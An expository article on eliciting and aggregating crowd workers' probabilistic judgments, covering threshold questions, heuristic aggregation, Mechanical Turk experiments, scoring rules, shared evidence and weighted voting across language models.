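Suppose carpet has a prior probability of 80%, samples are right 70% of the time and the only agent has three of them. His belief in carpet is 98%, 90%, 63% or 24% if he has seen three, two, one or no carpet samples, respectively. With a threshold of 50%, the principal learns whether his belief is 24%. She predicts granite if it is and carpet otherwise, and is wrong 15% of the time. With a threshold of 80%, his belief could be 63% or 24% when he answers "no more than 80%", and carpet is still slightly more likely than granite overall. She therefore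 predicts carpet whatever he answers, and is wrong 20% of the time.

Ho and colleagues find numerically that, for a wide range of parameters, the best threshold is the prior when there are many agents. This amounts to asking each agent whether he has seen more carpet or more granite samples.

The advantage is clearest if each agent has a single sample. With the same prior and accuracy, a carpet sample raises an agent's belief in carpet to 90%, and a granite sample lowers it to 63%. Both beliefs are above 50%, so every agent answers "carpet" to a 50% question and the principal learns nothing, even from 1,000 agents. With an 80% question, only agents with a carpet sample answer "carpet", so the principal learns every agent's sample. By the binomial formula, 11 answers then reduce her error from 20% to about 6%.

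If every agent has three samples, the 50% question is no longer useless, but it is inefficient. An agent answers "granite" only if all three samples show granite, which happens 34% of the time when the photograph shows granite and 3% of the time when it shows carpet. For the 80% question, the figures are 78% and 22%. By Chernoff information, a standard measure of how fast errors shrink as answers accumulate, one answer to the 80% question is worth about 1.7 answers to the 50% question. A single agent's answer has to overcome the prior by itself, but many agents' answers can overcome it together, so what matters then is how well each answer distinguishes the labels.

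### Turning the answers into a label

The principal must account for the threshold when she combines the answers. If she asks the 80% question, an agent who answers "no more than 80%" may still think carpet is more likely, so she shouldn't simply treat his answer as a vote for granite.

The exact method is to choose the label with the highest posterior probability given all the answers. If Dᵢ is the region that agent i picked, she chooses the label θ that maximizes

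p(θ) × p(D₁|θ) × p(D₂|θ) × … × p(D_m|θ).

To find p(D|θ), she lists every set of samples that would put an agent's belief in region D, and adds up the probabilities of those sets given that θ is correct. Because she doesn't know how many samples an agent has, she also needs a distribution over that number, and she averages the sum over it.

Suppose that half the agents have one sample and half have three, with the same prior and accuracy as before. An agent answers "no more than 80%" with probability 0.742 if the photograph shows granite and 0.258 if it shows carpet. Each such answer divides the odds of carpet by 2.9, and each "more than 80%" answer multiplies them by 2.9. The prior odds of carpet are 4 to 1, so if three of five agents answer "no more than 80%", carpet is still 58% likely, although a majority vote would choose granite. If four do, carpet is 14% likely.

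Ho and colleagues choose the options with the same calculation. For each set of options the principal could offer, they work out how often the exact method would find the correct label, and pick the set with the highest accuracy.

Since the best options and the exact rule are often complicated, they also propose a shortcut called heuristic aggregation. The principal assumes that every agent has the same number of samples n. For each option, she lists the possible sample counts that would lead an agent to choose it and takes their unweighted average. She then replaces each agent's answer with the average for that option, adds up these averages, and chooses the label most probable given the total.

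With n = 3 and the 80% question, an agent answers "more than 80%" after three carpet samples, or after two carpet and one granite. These two outcomes average 2.5 carpet and 0.5 granite, so carpet leads by 2. For the other answer the averages are reversed, and granite leads by 2. The method is like a vote in which the principal also counts the prior. With more than two options, it can give a confident answer more weight than a hesitant one.

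The heuristic can disagree with the exact method even if every agent actually has three samples. Suppose again that three agents out of five answer "no more than 80%". The heuristic gives granite a net lead of 2 samples, which divides the prior odds of 4 by 5.4 and leaves carpet 42% likely, so the principal chooses granite. The exact method divides the odds by only 3.6, which leaves carpet 52% likely. The heuristic overstates the evidence partly because its average gives equal weight to a unanimous set of samples and a two-to-one split, although the split is more common whichever label is correct. If every agent has one sample, each answer corresponds to only one set of counts, and the two methods agree.

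## Tests with crowd workers and the assumptions the methods need

Heuristic aggregation sometimes picks a different label from the exact method, so Ho and colleagues ran simulations to see how much accuracy it loses. They compared the best options with exact aggregation, the same options with the heuristic, and ordinary options with an ordinary vote. Across a range of priors, the heuristic's error was close to the minimum and well below that of the ordinary vote.

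The simulations also covered questions with three labels. The best reference distribution for a shadow partition was close to the prior. With three agents it was often slightly nearer to equal probabilities than the prior was, and with larger groups it matched the prior. In threshold partitions, the best cut-offs fell as the samples became noisier, since agents with poor evidence are rarely confident in any label.

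In these simulations, the same model generates the answers and combines them. One reviewer of Ho and colleagues' paper noted that one can't tell from such data how well the model fits real workers. Another thought the heuristic's estimates were biased and suggested approximating the exact method by random sampling. Ho and colleagues replied that a simple rule that performs very well would probably be more useful to practitioners.

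### Confidence ratings from an earlier study

The first real data came from Shah and Zhou, who had run nine tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. *Double or Nothing* (2014) describes one task in which workers matched 126 flags to Africa, Asia/Oceania, Europe, or none of these. In one version, 35 workers marked each answer "absolutely sure" or "moderately sure", or chose "I don't know".

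The bonus in that version started at 0.2 cents and depended on eight flags. An answer marked "absolutely sure" multiplied the bonus by 2 if correct and by 0 if wrong. An answer marked "moderately sure" multiplied it by 1.66 if correct and by 0.67 if wrong. To maximize his expected bonus, a worker should skip a flag if he is less than one-third sure of the answer and choose "absolutely sure" if he is more than about two-thirds sure.

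Shah and Zhou took a majority vote partly because nobody had yet designed a better method for data with skipped questions, and they left the use of confidence ratings as an open problem. To apply their heuristic, Ho and colleagues assumed that every worker had four samples and that ε was 0.85, so that a sample shows the correct label out of four 36% of the time. If the four labels are equally likely, a worker in this model is absolutely sure only when all four samples agree. The heuristic then counts an "absolutely sure" answer as a lead of four samples and a "moderately sure" answer as a lead of about two.

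This weighted vote beat majority voting on every dataset and for every number of workers. On the flags task, the only one they plot, the improvement was small but statistically significant throughout. Other values of n and ε often did better, so the result doesn't seem to depend on a lucky choice.

A reviewer objected that majority voting is the simplest possible baseline and ignores the prior. The reviewer wanted a comparison with the consensus models that crowdsourcing researchers already use, some of which estimate each worker's accuracy from the answers. Without that comparison, we know that the confidence ratings contain useful information, but not whether the method is a good way to extract it.

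### Carpet or granite

Ho and colleagues asked 200 workers on Mechanical Turk to label 20 blurred photographs of textures. They told the workers that 80% of the photographs showed carpet and the rest granite. Each worker received 10 cents plus a bonus for five randomly chosen photographs.

| | Plain version | 80% version |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 105 | 95 |
| Question | Carpet or granite? | Is the probability of carpet more than 80%, or no more than 80%? |
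| Bonus for a correct answer on carpet | 4 cents | 2 cents |
| Bonus for a correct answer on granite | 4 cents | 8 cents |
| Aggregation | Majority vote | Heuristic with n = 1 |

As the theory predicts, workers in the 80% version were more likely to choose the granite option (p < 0.01). The 80% version also led to considerably fewer wrong labels for groups of various sizes.

Ho and colleagues report that error rose when they swapped the aggregation methods, using the heuristic for the plain question and majority voting for the 80% question. This supports their claim that the aggregation must match the question. But they plotted only two of the four combinations. One reviewer wanted to see all four, and another asked for the numbers, which the main text of the published paper does not give.

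A third reviewer pointed out that the final accuracy was not much higher than the baseline's, and that the main gain was needing fewer workers to reach it. That gain is still useful to a principal who pays for each answer.

The reason the 80% version did better is less clear, because the wording and the payments changed together. Shah and Zhou warn that workers who spend a few minutes on a task for small sums can't be expected to understand a payment rule completely, and would not expect moderate changes in the amounts to affect their own results much. So the workers may have responded to the words "more than 80%" and given little thought to the 2 and 8 cents.

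The two versions also reward effort differently. In the plain version, a worker who answers "carpet" every time without looking expects 3.2 cents per scored photograph, and perfect answers earn 4 cents. In the 80% version, a worker who always gives the same answer expects 1.6 cents, and perfect answers earn 3.2 cents on average. Looking carefully can therefore add twice as much to the bonus in the 80% version, and some of the improvement may come from workers trying harder. (Ho and colleagues say that perfect answers would earn approximately the same bonus in both versions. The actual figures are 20 cents and 16 cents for five photographs, so the better version was also the cheaper one if everyone answered perfectly.)

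The experiment covers one texture task with a prior that everyone knew. Ho and colleagues did not ask workers for exact probabilities, although a reviewer requested that comparison. The comparison would show whether multiple choice is worth using, since exact probabilities are always better in theory. Neither the 2015 paper nor the 2016 one tests the question about two matching outcomes on people.

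### When the prior or the workers' ability is wrong

The principal removes the prior from every agent's report, so the effect of a mistake about the prior grows with the number of agents. Suppose ten people know nothing about a photograph and report 50% because they think carpet and granite are equally common. Alice, the principal, believes that everyone started from 80% carpet, so she divides the odds of carpet by 4 for each report. Her pooled odds of carpet are 4 × (1/4)¹⁰, or about 1 to 262,000, which makes her almost certain of granite although nobody has any evidence.

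A reviewer of a paper by Ho and colleagues asked what would happen if the assumed proportions were wrong. They replied that historical data often give a good estimate of the prior, and called robustness to wrong priors an important direction for future work. The reviewer doubted that old labels would help, because workers' labels are usually biased.

*Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2026) considers a principal who combines two experts' forecasts without knowing how their signals relate to the outcome. She gives up optimal aggregation and chooses the rule with the smallest worst-case regret, which guarantees a limit on how far she can fall short of someone who does know.

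For multiple-choice answers, the principal also needs to know how many samples agents tend to have. Another reviewer thought this needed justification. The published paper says that a principal familiar with the market may know the distribution of skill, and that in simulations the best options were robust to the choice of distribution.

An example suggests that a wrong assumption about the number of samples each agent has affects the principal's confidence more than her choice of label. Five agents answer the 80% question using samples that are right 70% of the time, and four of them answer "no more than 80%". Carpet is then 24% likely if each agent has one sample and 8% likely if each has three. The principal chooses granite in both cases, but she would be overconfident if she assumed three samples when the agents had one.

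### When the payments don't work as intended

The principal needs outcomes to score answers against, and the scored questions must resemble the rest. The reviewer who asked about the prior noted that sets of questions with known answers tend to contain too many easy ones. If half of the scored photographs showed granite, instead of one in five, workers who realised this would have a reason to answer "granite" more often. With bonuses of 2 and 8 cents, they should switch answers at a 94% chance of carpet instead of 80%, and the principal would then misread their answers.

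Risk aversion moves the threshold too. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) explains that a scoring rule that is proper for people who care only about expected payment need not be proper for people who also dislike risk. For example, a worker who values a bonus at its square root, so that 8 cents is worth only twice as much to him as 2 cents, will switch answers at 67% instead of 80%.

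*Double or Nothing* corrects for this by choosing payments whose values to the worker, rather than their amounts in cents, have the right ratio. For this worker, the bonuses would have to be in the ratio 1 to 16. But the principal has to know how the worker values money. Shah and Zhou think she can usually ignore the problem, because people who do tens or hundreds of small tasks a day soon earn close to their expected hourly wage.

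Both main papers also treat the agents' evidence as given, but real workers have to make an effort to get it. In *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, Li, Hartline and colleagues (2022) look for the rule that maximizes the difference in expected score between a forecaster who makes an effort and one who doesn't, with a limit on the highest score. For a single quantity, the forecaster's expected score under the best rule is lowest when his belief equals the prior and rises linearly as his belief moves away in either direction. The bonuses of 2 and 8 cents have exactly this form, with the lowest point at 80%, so the threshold Ho and colleagues chose for aggregation is also good for motivating workers.

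Li and colleagues show that the quadratic score, a standard rule, can fall arbitrarily far short of the best rule in a given setting, although it does reasonably well if the principal knows nothing about the setting. When there are many questions, adding up separate scores can also reward effort poorly, so they suggest letting the forecaster choose, after doing the work, which one question to be scored on.

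### When agents share evidence

If agents share evidence, the methods in both papers count it more than once. Suppose carpet and granite are equally likely, and ten agents have seen the same sample, which indicates carpet and is right 70% of the time. Each honestly reports a 70% chance of carpet. Multiplying their odds gives a probability of more than 99.9%, but the correct probability is still 70%.

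The principal could try to learn from past forecasts and outcomes how to combine the reports. Lin and Chen (2023), in *Sample Complexity of Forecast Aggregation*, calculate how much data she would need. There are n experts, each of whom sees one of m possible signals about a yes-or-no event. The principal wants a rule whose forecasts differ from the best possible combination of the reports by at most ε in mean squared difference. (This ε is unrelated to the noise in the label model.) Ignoring constants and logarithms, the number of past events she needs is at least

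mⁿ⁻²/ε,

and mⁿ/ε² is enough. If there are ten possible signals, each additional expert multiplies the lower bound by ten.

The cause is correlation between the experts' signals. Lin and Chen prove the lower bound by constructing cases in which the frequencies of each expert's signals are known but the frequencies of their combinations are not. A rule that combined the reports well would reveal the unknown frequencies, so finding it must be about as hard as estimating them all. If the signals are independent given the outcome, the best rule is to multiply odds, as in the previous section. Only the prior is then unknown, and about 1/ε² past events are enough however many experts there are.

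This may help explain why a plain average often beats more sophisticated methods in practice. Lin and Chen mention well-known studies of forecast combination that had only 24, 69, 87 and 100 data points.

In some cases, no amount of data about the reports is enough to combine them optimally. Suppose two experts each see a different fair coin flip, and the event happens if the flips differ. Together they know the outcome, but each always reports 50%.

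Asking experts different questions can solve problems that more data can't. Frongillo, Monroe and colleagues (2025), in *Robust forecast aggregation via additional queries*, give an example in which the principal wants to know the sum of several independent numbers, each with an expected value of zero. Each expert sees one private number and one number that all the experts share. Suppose the shared number is 4 and three experts have private numbers 1, −2 and 3. The sum is 6, but the experts forecast 5, 2 and 7, and the principal can't tell how much of each forecast comes from the shared number.

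She therefore asks the first expert to predict the second expert's forecast. He knows it includes the shared 4 and expects the private part to be zero, so he answers 4. She subtracts 4 from each forecast to get the private numbers, then adds them to the shared number to get 6.

The benefit is greatest with many experts. If there are 100 experts and all the numbers have a standard normal distribution, the best combination of the ordinary forecasts leaves 96% of the variance of the sum unexplained. With the extra question, the principal learns the sum exactly.

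The person eliciting the forecasts can use quadratic scores to pay both experts, scoring the first against the second's forecast and the second against the true sum. Because the second expert's payment depends on a real outcome, honest reporting is the only equilibrium, whereas ordinary peer prediction also has dishonest ones.

Frongillo, Monroe and colleagues extend the idea to experts whose evidence overlaps in any pattern, as long as the pieces of evidence are independent and the quantity of interest is their sum. The principal asks the first expert to forecast the sum. She asks the second how much he expects to remain after subtracting the first expert's answer, the third how much after subtracting the first two, and so on. The experts don't need to see each other's answers. In the example, they would say 5, −2 and 3, which add to 6. Each piece of evidence enters the total only once,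 through the first expert in the list who has it.

This takes one question per expert. If the principal can ask only d questions of n experts, the lowest error she can guarantee is 1 − d/n, where error is the share of the variance left unexplained. With 100 experts and 25 questions, the lowest guaranteed error is 75%. The worst case occurs when the experts have equally useful evidence and none of it overlaps, so a quarter of the experts have only a quarter of the information.

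The 2025 paper, which Frongillo also co-wrote, lists *Elicitation for Aggregation* among works that ask additional questions but need "narrow assumptions on the information structure" and give no robust guarantees. The new method has strong requirements too. The principal no longer has to know the prior, but the experts must know how everyone's evidence is related, and the last expert in the list has to reason about all the others. The results also require independent pieces of evidence, and the paper leaves correlated evidence for future work.

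Some evidence suggests that people can answer questions of this kind. In *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared*, Palley and Soll asked people for their own estimate and their prediction of everyone else's average estimate. They used the prediction to separate shared from private information, and found in several studies that this method can significantly outperform the simple average.

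### Combining the answers of language models

Researchers who put the same question to several language models face a similar problem, and often take a majority vote. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, cite the 2015 paper as part of the background to their alternative. If a question has K possible answers and the models' answers are independent given the correct one, the best method is a weighted vote in which a model with accuracy x has a weight of

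log((K − 1)x/(1 − x)).

Adding these logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the odds, as before. With four options, a model that is right 90% of the time gets 2.2 times the weight of one that is right 60% of the time.

The accuracies are usually unknown, but the models' correlations contain information about them. Suppose three models answer yes-or-no questions, and the pairs agree 74%, 66% and 62% of the time. If their errors are independent and all three are better than chance, their accuracies must be 90%, 80% and 70%. One of the methods that Ai and colleagues propose finds the accuracies that best fit such patterns of agreement, without needing to know any correct answers.

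They tested it on four models from 2024, including GPT-4o. The tasks were to predict which of two responses people prefer (UltraFeedback), answer exam questions (MMLU), and predict which women would drop out of a telephone programme on maternal health (ARMMAN).

| | Majority vote | Weighted vote | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 72.2% | 73.7% | 73.1% |
| MMLU | 89.3% | 90.4% | 91.0% |
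| ARMMAN | 85.2% | 85.8% | 85.3% |

The weighted vote beat majority voting in 47 of 48 cases across 16 combinations of models and three datasets, though the gains were small. It also did better when Ai and colleagues combined eight models, some from the same family.

Independence is still a doubtful assumption for language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors are correlated, especially among accurate models and models from the same developer. Models that make the same mistakes agree more often, so a method that infers accuracy from agreement may give them too much weight. On exam questions where at least two of the four models chose the same wrong answer, the weighted vote was right 25% of the time and majority voting 17%.

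*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how much shared errors can reduce the accuracy of a majority vote. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of 15 models answered correctly, but models that were wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 got 84.3% of the questions right, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.
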